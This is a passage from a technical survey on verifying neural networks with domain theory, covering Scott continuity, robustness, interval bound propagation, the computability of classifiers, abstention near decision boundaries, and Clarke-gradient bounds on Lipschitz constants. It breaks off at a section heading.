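A map f between domains is Scott-continuous if it is monotone, so that X ⊑ Y implies f(X) ⊑ f(Y), and preserves limits, so that applying f to the limit of a directed collection gives the limit of the results. For domains with a countable basis, checking that f preserves the limits of nested sequences is enough for the second condition.

Abramsky (2017), in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, explains why a program that works on improving approximations must meet both conditions. The program's output must stay correct whatever input arrives later, so more input can only add to the output. The program has also read only a finite part of its input when it produces each piece of output, so a finite part of the input must justify that piece, even when the whole input is infinite.

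Abramsky illustrates this with a stream of 0s and 1s and the question of whether it contains a 1. A program can output "yes" when it meets a 1 and output nothing otherwise, and this map from streams to outputs is Scott-continuous. If the map must also give "no" for the stream that consists only of 0s, it is still monotone but doesn't preserve limits, because it gives no answer after any finite number of 0s. If it gives "no" whenever no 1 has appeared so far, it isn't even monotone, because a later 1 would change "no" to "yes".

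John Myhill and John Shepherdson proved in 1955 that computable maps on partial functions have both properties. The general principle is called Scott's thesis. Its converse is false, because the map that sends every input to one fixed real number is Scott-continuous even if no program can compute that number.

Interval bound propagation is Scott-continuous. If nested boxes have lower ends l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … and upper ends u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ …, their intersection is the box whose ends are the limits l and u. The bounds on the weighted sums depend continuously on the ends of the box, and the usual activation functions are continuous. The bounds for the nested boxes therefore converge to the bounds for their intersection. A composition of Scott-continuous maps is Scott-continuous, so it is enough to check one layer at a time.

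CROWN with its default lines is not monotone, since its bounds can get looser when the box shrinks. This does not contradict Scott's thesis, because CROWN treats a box as a complete input and not as a first approximation to something smaller. A program that runs CROWN on ever smaller boxes can keep its output from getting looser by intersecting each new result with the earlier ones.

### Robust maps are the Scott-continuous ones

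The link between domains and robustness comes from work on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, as a bouncing ball does. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues, 2017) studies maps that take a set of starting states to the set of states reachable from it. The corresponding map for a continuous network N takes a compact set X of inputs to the set N(X) of outputs.

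For a closed set C, let C_δ be C with a margin of width δ around it. A monotone map A on closed sets is robust if for every C and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

A(C_δ) ⊆ A(C)_ε.

This definition formalizes global robustness. It uses closed sets because imprecise measurements cannot distinguish a set from its closure, for example (0, 1) from [0, 1].

Moggi and colleagues proved that if the input and output spaces are compact, a monotone map on closed sets is robust exactly when it is Scott-continuous. Their proof compares two topologies, but a short argument gives the same result using the fact that, in a compact space, nested closed sets eventually fit inside any margin around their intersection.

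Suppose A is Scott-continuous. The sets C_δ shrink to C as δ goes to 0, so the sets A(C_δ) shrink to A(C). For small enough δ they fit inside A(C)_ε, so A is robust.

Now suppose A is robust, and let K be the intersection of nested closed sets K₁ ⊇ K₂ ⊇ …. By the definition of robustness, for any ε there is a δ such that A(K_δ) lies inside A(K)_ε. Some Kₙ fits inside K_δ, so A(Kₙ) lies inside A(K_δ) and therefore inside A(K)_ε. Since this holds for every ε, the intersection of the sets A(Kₙ) lies inside A(K). Each A(Kₙ) also contains A(K) because A is monotone, so the intersection is exactly A(K).

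The definition of robustness uses distances, whereas Scott continuity uses only containment. Farjudian and Moggi (2023), in *Robustness, Scott continuity, and computability*, point out that robustness on compact spaces therefore depends only on the topology, not on the choice of metric. On a bounded region of n-dimensional space, a map that is robust in the maximum norm is also robust in the Euclidean norm. The theorem also connects robustness with computability, since a program that receives only approximations to its input can't compute a map that isn't robust.

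This kind of robustness is weak in that it sets no minimum for δ. The function 1000·ReLU(x) is robust, though keeping the output within 0.1 of its original value can require a δ of at most 0.0001. Every continuous network is robust in this sense on a bounded region, including those with adversarial examples. To certify a radius, we still need a number such as a Lipschitz constant.

### The tightest robust approximation

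Some maps are not robust. Moggi and colleagues give the example of a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its size until it reaches a limit M. If it starts at exactly 0, it stays there, but from any positive start it grows to M. Let A(C) be the set of values reachable from a set C of starting values, together with any values they approach. Then A({0}) = {0}, but A([0, M/2ⁿ]) = [0, M] for every n. The starting sets shrink to {0} as n grows, but the results stay the same, so A is not Scott-continuous. The result A({0}) = {0} is correct, but it is useless if we know the starting value only to within some error.

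To repair such a map, we apply it to slightly larger sets and keep only what all the results have in common:

```
A°(C) = intersection of all A(B) with B ≪ C
```

In the example, every set B way below {0} contains some positive numbers, so A°({0}) = [0, M]. Zhou and colleagues state the formula for monotone maps between compact spaces. In *System Analysis and Robustness*, Moggi, Farjudian and Taha (2019) write it as the intersection of A(C_δ) over all margins δ > 0.

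The map A° is sound, because every A(B) contains A(C). It is also the tightest robust map that is sound for A. Suppose A′ is another robust map with A(C) ⊆ A′(C) for every C. Robustness makes A′(C) equal to the intersection of the sets A′(C_δ). Each A′(C_δ) contains A(C_δ), so A′(C) contains A°(C).

B need only range over a countable basis, such as the finite unions of rational boxes. If a program can evaluate A on these sets, the intersection of the first hundred results is a valid enclosure, and further results can only tighten it. But the formula does not give a program for evaluating A. Farjudian and Moggi note that every monotone map has a best Scott-continuous approximation but, in general, no best computable one.

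A° can be imprecise even though it is the tightest robust approximation. In the example, [0, M] is the whole range of possible values, so it gives no information. For a classifier, the formula returns more than one class at points on the decision boundary, because every margin around such a point contains inputs from both sides.

### Unbounded and infinite-dimensional inputs

The theorem needs compactness. On the whole real line, the closed sets [1, ∞), [2, ∞), [3, ∞), … shrink to the empty set. A safety check that returns "safe" for the empty set of inputs and "may fail" for every other set is robust, since a margin around the empty set is still empty. But it isn't Scott-continuous, because it returns "may fail" for every [n, ∞) and "safe" for their limit.

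Moggi, Farjudian and Taha prove that a weaker condition, a compact output space, is enough for a tightest robust approximation to exist. If the output space isn't compact, some maps have no such approximation, unless the input space consists of isolated points.

For networks with finitely many inputs, we can restrict the inputs to [−M, M]ⁿ, which is compact. In infinite-dimensional spaces, closed and bounded sets can fail to be compact. Farjudian and Moggi list cases where such spaces arise: probability distributions over infinitely many states, continuous functions as inputs, solutions of partial differential equations, and the feature spaces of kernel methods, which compare data points in a space of functions.

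The simplest example is ℓ², the space of infinite sequences whose squares have a finite sum. Let the input space be its closed ball of radius 2, and let eₖ be the sequence with a 1 in place k and 0 elsewhere. Now consider the sets

Cₙ = {0} ∪ {2eₙ, 2eₙ₊₁, 2eₙ₊₂, …}.

The sets Cₙ are closed and nested, and only 0 lies in all of them. But each Cₙ contains points at distance 2 from 0, so none of them fits inside the unit ball. The unit ball is therefore not way below {0}, even though 0 is at its centre. The same construction works for any closed set that leaves out even a small ball, because we can put the extra points in that ball. Only the whole space is way below {0}, and it carries no information. The closed sets, ordered by reverse inclusion, therefore have no basis.

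One remedy is to make the space compact, by adding points or changing its topology, and then answer the robustness question in the new space. Farjudian and Moggi did this for several spaces of sequences, but lost precision. In their compact version of the unit ball of ℓ², the points e₁, e₂, e₃, … converge to 0, because each coordinate does. The enclosure of the set {e₁, e₂, …} therefore includes 0, although 0 is at distance 1 from every point of the set. If 0 is the unsafe state, the method can't prove that the set avoids it.

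Bennett and Farjudian (2026), in *Robustness Analysis via Horofunction Compactification*, use a construction by the geometer Mikhail Gromov that avoids this loss. They fix a base point x₀ and represent each point z by the function

h_z(x) = d(x, z) − d(x₀, z),

which gives how much farther x is from z than x₀ is. The new space consists of these functions and their pointwise limits. If z moves by a distance t, each of the two terms changes by at most t, so h_z changes by at most 2t. Small changes in the original space thus stay small in the new one. Bennett and Farjudian prove that this is enough to transfer robustness: a Scott-continuous safety check on the compact space gives a robust check on the original space.

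In ℓ² with base point 0, the functions for e₁, e₂, … converge to √(1 + ‖x‖²) − 1, while the function for 0 is ‖x‖. At a point x of length 1, their values are about 0.41 and 1, so the limit is a new point, different from 0. Translating the enclosure back to ℓ² gives exactly the set {e₁, e₂, …}, and the check can prove that this set does not contain 0.

The construction solves only part of the problem. It gives a true compactification only for some spaces, among them the separable reflexive Banach spaces, which include ℓₚ for 1 < p < ∞. It can't preserve all distances, because no complete space that isn't compact embeds in a compact one without distortion. Bennett and Farjudian give an explicit countable basis for ℓₚ, but they leave open when a computer can work with the new domain in general, and they don't treat the function spaces Lₚ. They demonstrate the gain in precision on one set, and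 their transfer result covers checks with two possible answers.

*Robust Topology and the Hausdorff-Smyth Monad on Metric Spaces over Continuous Quantales* (Dagnino, Farjudian and Moggi, 2025) generalises in another direction, by allowing distances that are not real numbers. It proves that every topology comes from a distance of this general kind.

### Robust extensions of regressors

These difficulties don't arise for ordinary networks, because an image has finitely many pixels with bounded values. For a continuous regressor N on [−M, M]ⁿ, the map from a set of inputs X to the set of outputs N(X) is already robust. But computing N(X) exactly is usually too hard, so a program needs a simpler map that is still robust.

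Zhou and colleagues prove that any Scott-continuous interval extension Ñ of N provides one. Their theorem covers feedforward regressors with one output and Lipschitz activation functions, and it defines

```
N̂(X) = Ñ(X□)
```

for every compact set X of inputs. The program encloses X in its smallest box X□, applies the interval method, and treats the resulting interval as a compact set. All three steps are Scott-continuous, so N̂ is too, and by the theorem of Moggi and colleagues it is robust. At a single point x, the smallest box is the point itself and Ñ returns N(x), so N̂ is exact there.

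Ñ can be the canonical interval extension, which returns the smallest interval containing all outputs for the box but can take a lot of computation. It can also be IBP. For the network N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) and the input set X = {0, 1}, the only true output is 1, but IBP returns [0, 2] on [0, 1], the smallest box containing X. If we add a margin δ < 1 to X, the result becomes [−2δ, 2 + δ]. Each endpoint moves by at most 2δ, so this loose bound still satisfies the definition of robustness with δ = ε/2.

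### A test for convergence

For someone who writes or chooses a verifier, this leads to a test with two parts. Suppose an interval method F is sound and monotone. Its bounds converge to the true value f(x) on every sequence of boxes that shrinks to x if

- F is exact at x, meaning that F({x}) contains only f(x), and
- F preserves limits at x, as Scott continuity requires.

If a method F isn't exact at points or doesn't preserve limits, its bounds stay too wide on some sequence of shrinking boxes, however long we compute. If F isn't exact at x, its result for every box around x contains F({x}), which is already too wide, because F is monotone. If F is exact but doesn't preserve limits, the intersection of its results on some such sequence contains more than f(x).

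A method can be sound and still fail. Suppose a program widens every IBP result by 0.01 at both ends, as an allowance for rounding errors. A variant leaves out the margin when the box is a single point. For the network N and a point x between 0 and 1, where the true output is 1, the results are:

| Method | Result at x itself | Limit on boxes shrinking to x |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
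| IBP with a fixed margin | [0.99, 1.01] | [0.99, 1.01] |
| IBP with a fixed margin except at single points | [1, 1] | [0.99, 1.01] |

The program with the fixed margin is Scott-continuous but not exact at points. The variant is exact at points and meets the definition of an interval extension, but it isn't Scott-continuous. Neither can prove that N is at least 0.995, no matter how finely we split the input. A margin that shrinks with the box would solve the problem.

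For methods that aren't monotone, such as CROWN, failing the test proves nothing, because their bounds may converge anyway.

The test also gives no rate of convergence. Interval arithmetic applied to √x − √x passes it, although it converges slowly near 0. To predict the amount of splitting, we need a constant such as the one in Moore's theorem. However, the test doesn't depend on the type of model. *Non-algebraic domains for system analysis* (Li, 2024) applies the same domain-theoretic approach to differential equations and to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step.

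If the function f jumps at x, no sound method can converge there, because every box with x in its interior contains inputs on both sides of the jump, and a sound result has to include both values. As Moggi, Farjudian and Taha describe, a monotone method for such a function can be exact at every point or Scott-continuous, but not both. Regressors with the usual activation functions have no jumps, but the slope of a ReLU network jumps, and so does every classifier that uses more than one class.

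## Why can a classifier not be certified at every input?

Because classes are discrete, a classifier that assigns more than one class on a connected region of inputs (one that doesn't fall into separate pieces) must jump from one class to another somewhere in that region. No sound method can certify the inputs where it jumps. This holds for any classifier, whether or not it is a neural network.

### Why the class has to jump

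A classifier N assigns one of finitely many classes to every point of the box [−M, M]ⁿ. Different classes are at distance 1 from each other, so N is continuous at x only if all inputs close enough to x have the same class as x. Zhou and colleagues prove that N is continuous everywhere only if it is constant. If N were continuous, the inputs in each class would form an open set, so the classes would divide the box into disjoint open sets. The box is connected, so only one of these sets could be nonempty.

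Bisection gives a more concrete proof. Suppose that a and b have different classes. The midpoint of the line segment between them differs in class from a or from b, so at least one half of the segment has ends of different classes. We keep such a half and repeat the step. The segments shrink to a single point p, and every ball around p contains two inputs of different classes, so N is not continuous at p.

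### Why no program gets every input right

In computable analysis, the theory of computation with real numbers, a program receives a real input as a sequence of ever better approximations. Suppose the program outputs a class after reading only that x lies within 0.001 of 0.25. Any other input in that range could have started with the same approximations, so it gets the same class. A computable classifier is therefore continuous, and hence constant, so no program can compute a non-constant classifier correctly at every real input in the box.

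Ordinary software always outputs a class because it rounds its inputs. For example, a program can read x to two decimal places and compare the result with 0, but when x is very close to 0, the answer depends on which approximation the program receives. This problem disappears if the input is an exact fraction and the network is a ReLU network whose weights are also fractions, because the program can then compute the outputs exactly and compare them.

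Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* that a classifier is computable exactly when every class is semi-decidable. A class is semi-decidable if a program can confirm in finite time that an input belongs to it, though the program may run forever on inputs that don't. For example, if every input x lies in (0, 1) or (2, 3), with one interval for each class, a program can classify x by comparing it with 1.5.

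They also state that a classifier is not computable whenever two of its classes are at distance zero. As worded, this is too strong, because the obstacle is an input that lies on the boundary between the classes. The intervals (0, 1) and (1, 2) are at distance zero, but if 1 is not a possible input, a program can classify every input by reading closer approximations until they exclude 1, which always happens eventually.

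The jump comes from the last step, which picks the largest output, not from the network's real-valued outputs themselves. Those outputs are computable when the weights and activation function are computable.

The obstacle disappears if the set of inputs is finite, as with images that have 256 brightness levels per pixel, because a program could in principle store the class of every image in a table. But Boche and colleagues point out that no algorithm can determine in general whether the problem with rounded inputs faithfully represents the original. Suppose the class changes at 0.3 and we round inputs to whole numbers, so that the rounded version changes class at 0.5. The two versions disagree between 0.3 and 0.5, and no program can decide for every real x whether it lies in that range.

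### Returning both classes at the boundary

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier on [−1, 1] that assigns class c₁ to every x ≤ 0 and class c₂ to every x > 0. Let A(X) be the set of classes that occur in a set X of inputs. Then A({0}) = {c₁}, but A([−1/2ⁿ, 1/2ⁿ]) = {c₁, c₂} for every n, so A does not preserve limits and is not robust. Its tightest robust approximation A°, which keeps only what holds with some margin around X, differs from A only at the boundary:

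| Set of inputs X | A(X) | A°(X) |
|---|---|---|
| {x} with x < 0 | {c₁} | {c₁} |
| {0} | {c₁} | {c₁, c₂} |
| [−0.5, 0] | {c₁} | {c₁, c₂} |
| {x} with x > 0 | {c₂} | {c₂} |

The result at 0 would be the same if the classifier assigned 0 to c₂.

Zhou and colleagues prove that every robust approximation of a non-constant classifier N returns several classes for at least one input point. If it returned only one class for each input x, that class would have to be N(x) by soundness. Robustness would then make N continuous and therefore constant.

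The tightest approximation returns several classes only on the boundaries between classes. These boundaries usually have measure zero, so an input drawn at random from the box almost never lands on one. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether A° is computable in general and note that little is known about the running time even when it is computable.

Practical methods are undecided on a wider band. Suppose the lead of c₂ over c₁ is

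g(x) = ReLU(2x + 2) − ReLU(x + 2),

which equals x on [−1, 1]. If the input can be anywhere within h of x, both classes are possible only when x is within h of 0. IBP treats the two ReLUs as independent and bounds the lead by [x − 3h, x + 3h], so it is undecided up to a distance of 3h. For h = 0.1, the undecided band covers 30% of the interval [−1, 1] instead of 10%. Splitting the input box narrows the band towards the true one but cannot remove it.

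### No useful classifier is robust everywhere

If global robustness means that the class never changes within some fixed distance r > 0 of any input, then no non-constant classifier on a connected region is globally robust, however small r is.

We can blend a greyscale image of a 3 into one of a 7 in ten equal steps. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, each step changes every pixel by at most 0.1. If the classifier recognises both digits, the class must change in at least one step, so the requirement fails for r = 0.1. For a smaller r, we take more steps.

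This argument doesn't use continuity, so it also applies to stored images with 256 brightness levels, as long as r is at least 1/255. Restricting the inputs to a finite set therefore makes the classifier computable but does not make it globally robust.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, reach the same conclusion and also apply it to changes such as brightness and rotation. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) gives a topological version, in which a strict two-class classifier can be stable only on a disconnected space.

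One way to avoid this problem is therefore to restrict the inputs to a disconnected set. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) considers only well-separated sets of data, with a separation of at least 2δ, so that a small change to an input cannot change its true class. Such a restriction is hard to specify for real images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that meaningful inputs generally have no formal description, so their own property covers all inputs, including noise.

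### Abstaining near the boundary

A classifier can also decline to answer near the decision boundary. *Playing it Safe* (2019) considers a rule that abstains whenever an input is within some threshold distance of the boundary, but computing this distance is generally infeasible for neural networks. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance, so a rule based on attacks may output a class when it should abstain.

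Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use a lower bound instead. They add an abstaining answer ⊥ and call a classifier ε-globally robust if two inputs within distance ε never receive two different classes. One of the two may receive ⊥. Let yᵢ be the network's output for class i, let Kᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that output, and let j be the predicted class. The score of the abstaining answer is

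```
y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of  yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε
```

and the classifier answers j only if yⱼ is greater than y⊥. Within distance ε, the output for j falls by at most Kⱼε and a rival's output rises by at most Kᵢε, so no rival can overtake j. In the earlier two-class network, with outputs 2·ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), the constants are 2 and 1. Take ε = 0.1. At (0.5, 0.4) the outputs are 1.0 and 0.4, and y⊥ is 0.7, so the answer is A. At (0.3, 0.4) the outputs are 0.6 and 0.4, y⊥ is again 0.7, and the classifier abstains.

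This rule makes each answered input locally robust at radius ε. Applying the rule with radius ε/2 is enough for ε-global robustness. If two inputs within distance ε of each other received different classes, their midpoint would be within ε/2 of both, so the original network would have to assign it both classes, which is impossible.

The abstaining band must be at least ε wide, since regions with different answers must be that far apart. For the classifier with lead g(x) = x, the outputs ReLU(2x + 2) and ReLU(x + 2) have Lipschitz constants 2 and 1, so the rule with ε/2 abstains within 1.5ε of the boundary and the band is 3ε wide. Leino and colleagues give a tighter version that uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference between outputs. That constant is 1 here, so the band shrinks to the minimum width ε.

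A classifier that always abstains is also globally robust, so the guarantee is informative only when reported with certified accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues achieved 63% certified accuracy for changes of Euclidean length up to 1.58.

If ⊥ is an ordinary label that the program must output in finite time, the classifier is still not computable. Boche and colleagues point out that an added "unknown" class has its own boundaries with the other classes. The same problem affects an exit flag, an extra output that indicates whether the main result is reliable. A flag that outputs either "reliable" or "unreliable" for every input is itself a two-class classifier, so on a connected region it is computable only if it never changes.

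A one-sided flag, which only confirms reliability, can work. Suppose the true label is −1 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x > 0, and a program approximates it by (2/π)·arctan(x). A flag can confirm that the error is below 0.1 whenever |x| is greater than about 6.31, and give no answer for all other inputs.

Crook, Morgan and colleagues build this idea into the definition of a classifier in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*. Their program either outputs a class after finitely many steps or runs forever without giving an answer, which they denote by ⊥. Continuity then requires only that the inputs of each class form an open set, so a connected region can contain inputs of several classes. For example, a support vector machine that separates two classes by a flat surface gives one class on each side and no answer on the surface.

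With more than two classes, a set of classes is more informative than ⊥. Near the boundary between c₁ and c₂, the result {c₁, c₂} still excludes c₃.

### Requiring a margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen weaken the property instead of changing the classifier. A prediction's confidence is the lead of its class over the next-highest class, and they require the class to stay the same only for inputs with confidence at least δ. They look for the smallest δ that makes this property true. In the two-class network, a change of size 0.1 can reduce the confidence by at most 3·0.1 = 0.3, so the property holds for every δ above 0.3. It fails at δ = 0.3, because the input (0.5, 0.7) has confidence 0.3 and the change (−0.1, +0.1) produces a tie.

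The verifier VHAGaR computes lower and upper bounds on the smallest δ by mixed-integer programming. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, against 154.7 for Marabou, an existing verifier. For one network that reads handwritten digits, VHAGaR found the exact lead above which blackening a 3×3 square at the centre cannot turn a 2 into a 3. Sampling gave a value about a third of the exact one, which would have certified some images of a 2 that the blackened square can turn into a 3.

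A required lead is specific to one network, since multiplying all outputs by 10 multiplies the lead by 10 without changing any class. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) also uses a confidence threshold, so low-confidence inputs near the boundary do not count as counterexamples. A two-safety property concerns pairs of inputs, which makes it harder to verify than local robustness.

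Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found that this property can fail even for networks that seem secure. The property forbids any change from a confident answer to another class, even if the new answer has low confidence. Their symmetric version forbids a change only if both answers are confident. This is Leino and colleagues' definition with low-confidence answers treated as ⊥. If we measure confidence by the lead, the symmetric version reduces the required margin in the two-class network from 0.3 to 0.15, because a violation requires the lead to fall from above δ to below −δ.

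For the classifier with lead x, exact bounds on the lead and changes of size up to r, the repairs compare as follows:

| Repair | Inputs without a guarantee | Guarantee for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Set of classes (A°) | x = 0 | The class of x itself is certain |
| Abstaining | \|x\| ≤ r/2 | Two answered inputs within r have the same class |
| Margin for one input | \|x\| ≤ r | No input within r has another class |
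| Margin for both inputs | \|x\| ≤ r/2 | Two confident inputs within r have the same class |

Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, tracks two inputs through the network together and uses zonotopes to bound the difference between them. It handles networks up to 500 ReLUs wide, and others with six layers of 50 ReLUs. The previous method for confidence-based robustness handled up to 15 ReLUs, while verifiers for local robustness handle thousands of neurons.

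### Questions that a program can answer

Once "no answer" is allowed, many verification questions become computable. Crook and colleagues prove this for any computable classifier in their sense, including neural networks and support vector machines. The region in question must be closed and bounded, and its description must let a program both cover it with small boxes and find points in it. A program can then

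- confirm that some input in the region has class n, if this is true;
- confirm that every input in the region has class n, if this is true;
- decide whether the whole region has a single class, with no answer if some inputs are unclassified and no two different classes occur;
- decide whether the class is constant within distance ε of x, with no answer in borderline cases.

To confirm that every input in the region has class n, the program searches for a finite set of small boxes that covers the region, where the classifier outputs n on each box. If every input does have class n, such a cover exists because the region is compact. To confirm that some input has class n, the program tries more and more points of the region.

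In the two-class network, where the true radius at (0.5, 0.4) is 0.2, the program gives an answer for every ε except 0.2, so testing other values still gives the radius to any accuracy. In general, the largest safe radius is computable if no unclassified gap separates it from the distance to the nearest input of another class.

These results are compatible with those of Boche and colleagues, who ask whether a given classification problem has a computable classifier at all. Crook and colleagues start from a computable classifier that may give no answer on some inputs, and ask what a program can verify about it, without making claims about running time.

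A verifier need not return "no answer" if the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is, and the property involves only addition, multiplication and comparison. Crook and colleagues note that an algorithm can then always answer yes or no, because the theory of real closed fields, a part of algebra, is decidable, but that the computation is infeasible in practice. Extending this approach to sigmoid activations appears to depend on Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about the exponential function.

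## How is the slope of a network with kinks bounded, and when is the bound exact?

The slope of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, so there we return a set of slopes, just as we return a set of classes at a classifier's decision boundary. The resulting bound is sound if the set contains every slope that occurs nearby, and exact if it also contains no steeper slope. Boxes of slopes meet the first condition, but a network with two neurons shows that they can fail the second, although Zhou and colleagues published a proof that they meet both for almost all ReLU networks.

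### The Clarke gradient

ReLU has no slope at its kink, x = 0. But by Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function on an open region has an ordinary gradient everywhere except on a set of measure zero.

The Clarke gradient, which Frank Clarke introduced in 1975, extends the gradient to kinks by using the gradients at nearby points. If a sequence of points converges to x and avoids the kinks, the gradients at those points may converge to a limit. The Clarke gradient at x is the convex hull of all such limits, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. For ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 from the left and 1 from the right, so the Clarke gradient is the interval [0, 1]. For |x| at 0, it is [−1, 1].

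The set includes the numbers between 0 and 1 because the average slope of ReLU across the kink can be any of them. For example, from x = −1 to x = 3, ReLU rises by 3 over a distance of 4, so its average slope is 0.75.

The Clarke gradient of ReLU at 0 is also the set of slopes λ for which the line λx stays on or below the graph of ReLU, which is [0, 1]. This description holds for convex functions but not in general. For example, −ReLU(x) has the Clarke gradient [−1, 0] at 0, but no line through the origin stays on or below its graph.

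*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, defines the Clarke gradient through directional derivatives and then uses Rademacher's theorem to derive the description by limits. If a function is continuously differentiable, its Clarke gradient contains only the ordinary gradient.

Jordan and Dimakis use the Clarke gradient as the set of slopes at each kink, so the Lipschitz constant over an open region is the largest dual norm of any element of the Clarke gradients there. Taking the convex hull does not change this maximum, because a norm on a convex set is largest at a corner, and every corner is a limit of ordinary gradients. In theory we could therefore skip the kinks, but a program that works with boxes can't, because when a box straddles a kink, the program has to compute one result that covers both sides.

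### The L-derivative

The computer scientist Abbas Edalat defined a derivative that fits domain theory directly and doesn't start from gradients. It collects facts about average slopes. Take an open set O and a nonempty compact convex set b of possible slopes. The pair (O, b) describes f correctly if, for all x and y in O,

f(x) − f(y) = β·(x − y) for some β in b.

Each correct pair gives a step function, which has the value b on O and carries no information elsewhere. The L-derivative of f is the least upper bound of all these step functions in the information order. Its value at a point x is therefore the intersection of the sets b from all correct pairs whose open set O contains x.

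For ReLU, the pair O = (−1, 1) and b = [0, 1] is correct. A smaller O around 0 does not allow a smaller b, because O still contains two negative points, where the slope is 0, and two positive points, where it is 1, and b must contain both slopes. So the L-derivative at 0 is [0, 1]. At x = 0.5 we can use O = (0.25, 0.75) and b = {1}, which gives the ordinary slope 1. The function √|x| is infinitely steep at 0, so no bounded set b works near 0, and its L-derivative there is the whole real line.

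According to Zhou and colleagues, Edalat proved in 2008 that the L-derivative of a Lipschitz function equals its Clarke gradient in finite-dimensional spaces, and Peter Hertling extended this to infinite-dimensional Banach spaces in 2017. The result lets researchers use Clarke's theory of functions with kinks in domain theory. It also satisfies one of the two conditions in the earlier test for convergence, because the L-derivative preserves limits, meaning that close enough to x, all slopes lie within any chosen margin of the set at x. The other condition, exactness at single points, depends on how a program computes the set.

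### Multiplying boxes of slopes

A network is a composition of layers, so a chain rule can bound its slopes. For a composition f(x) = g(h(x)), Clarke's chain rule multiplies every slope of g at h(x) by every slope of h at x. Unlike the ordinary chain rule, it doesn't guarantee equality, only that the Clarke gradient of f lies inside the closed convex hull of these products.

To save computation, Zhou and colleagues replace the convex sets with boxes in the definition of the L-derivative and call the result the L̂-derivative, here the box derivative. At each point it is the smallest box around the Clarke gradient. For a function with several outputs it is a matrix of intervals, and the chain rule becomes a product of such matrices. For a ReLU network on a box X of inputs, the rule encloses all slopes by

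```
Wₖ₊₁ · Dₖ · Wₖ · … · D₁ · W₁
```

Here Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with one entry for each neuron of layer i. If interval bound propagation gives the neuron's weighted sum the bounds l and u on X, its entry is

```
0        if u < 0
1        if l > 0
[0, 1]   otherwise
```

The product gives one interval of slopes for each input, and together these intervals form a box. Zhou and colleagues measure the box in the dual norm by adding the absolute values of its intervals. For example, the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 2] has the norm [0, 1] + [0, 2] = [0, 3]. The upper end, 3, is the bound on the Lipschitz constant.

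At any point, the Clarke gradient lies inside the box derivative, which lies inside the result of the box chain rule, so the bound is sound. But either containment can be strict, and each then causes a different kind of imprecision.

The first kind of overestimate arises because the smallest box around a set can contain points outside the set. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the Euclidean norm, f(x, y) = √(x² + y²). Away from the origin, its gradient has length 1 and points away from the origin. Gradients near the origin take every direction, so their limits at the origin form the unit circle, and the Clarke gradient there is the convex hull of that circle, the unit disc. The smallest box around the disc is the square [−1, 1]². For points (a, b) in the disc, the maximum of |a| + |b| is √2, which is the true Lipschitz constant of f in the maximum norm. Over the square, the maximum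 is 2, reached at the corners. In n dimensions, the true constant is √n and the box gives n.

The second kind is the dependency problem, applied to slopes. The network

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

is zero everywhere, so its Clarke gradient is {0}. At x = 0 the chain rule gives each neuron the slopes [0, 1], and their difference is [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The network has Lipschitz constant 0, but the bound is 1. With output weights of 1000 and −1000 the bound would be 1000. Clarke's own chain rule also gives [−1, 1] here, so convex sets do not help.

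Splitting the input tightens the bounds on outputs but not these bounds on slopes, because each neuron's interval of slopes stays [0, 1] on every box that contains 0, even when the box is just the point 0.

Choosing one slope at the kink avoids intervals but can give a wrong answer. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as

x = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, and so returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. The same convention can also produce an underestimate. For x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it gives 0 at x = 0. The box chain rule gives [0, 2] for both formulas, which is loose but contains the true slope.

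### Networks without kinks

If every activation function is continuously differentiable, each neuron has a single slope at each point, so the interval matrices contain ordinary numbers and the box chain rule reduces to the usual chain rule. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method is exact at individual points for differentiable networks. On a box of positive size it still overestimates, but the excess goes to zero as the box shrinks to a point.

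The softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βx))/β, is a smooth version of ReLU, and a larger β makes its bend sharper. Its slope is 1/(1 + e^(−βx)). If we replace both ReLUs in the zero network by softplus, the chain rule on [−h, h] bounds the slope by ±tanh(βh/2):

| Half-width h | Softplus, β = 10 | Softplus, β = 100 | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.46 | ±1.00 | ±1 |
| 0.01 | ±0.05 | ±0.46 | ±1 |
| 0.001 | ±0.005 | ±0.05 | ±1 |

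Because softplus is smooth, its bound converges to the true slope 0 for every β as the boxes shrink, but a bend ten times as sharp needs boxes a tenth as wide for the same accuracy.

The condition has to hold for the activation functions, not just for the function the network computes. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes the smooth function x, but the chain rule gives [0, 2] for its slope at 0.

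Zhou and colleagues state that the L-derivative equals the ordinary derivative wherever the latter exists. This is slightly too strong, because the slopes must also be continuous. The function x²·sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0, has slope 0 there, but its slopes near 0 oscillate between about −1 and 1, so its Clarke gradient at 0 is [−1, 1]. Sigmoid, tanh and softplus have continuous slopes, so the statement holds for them.

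### The claim for networks in general position

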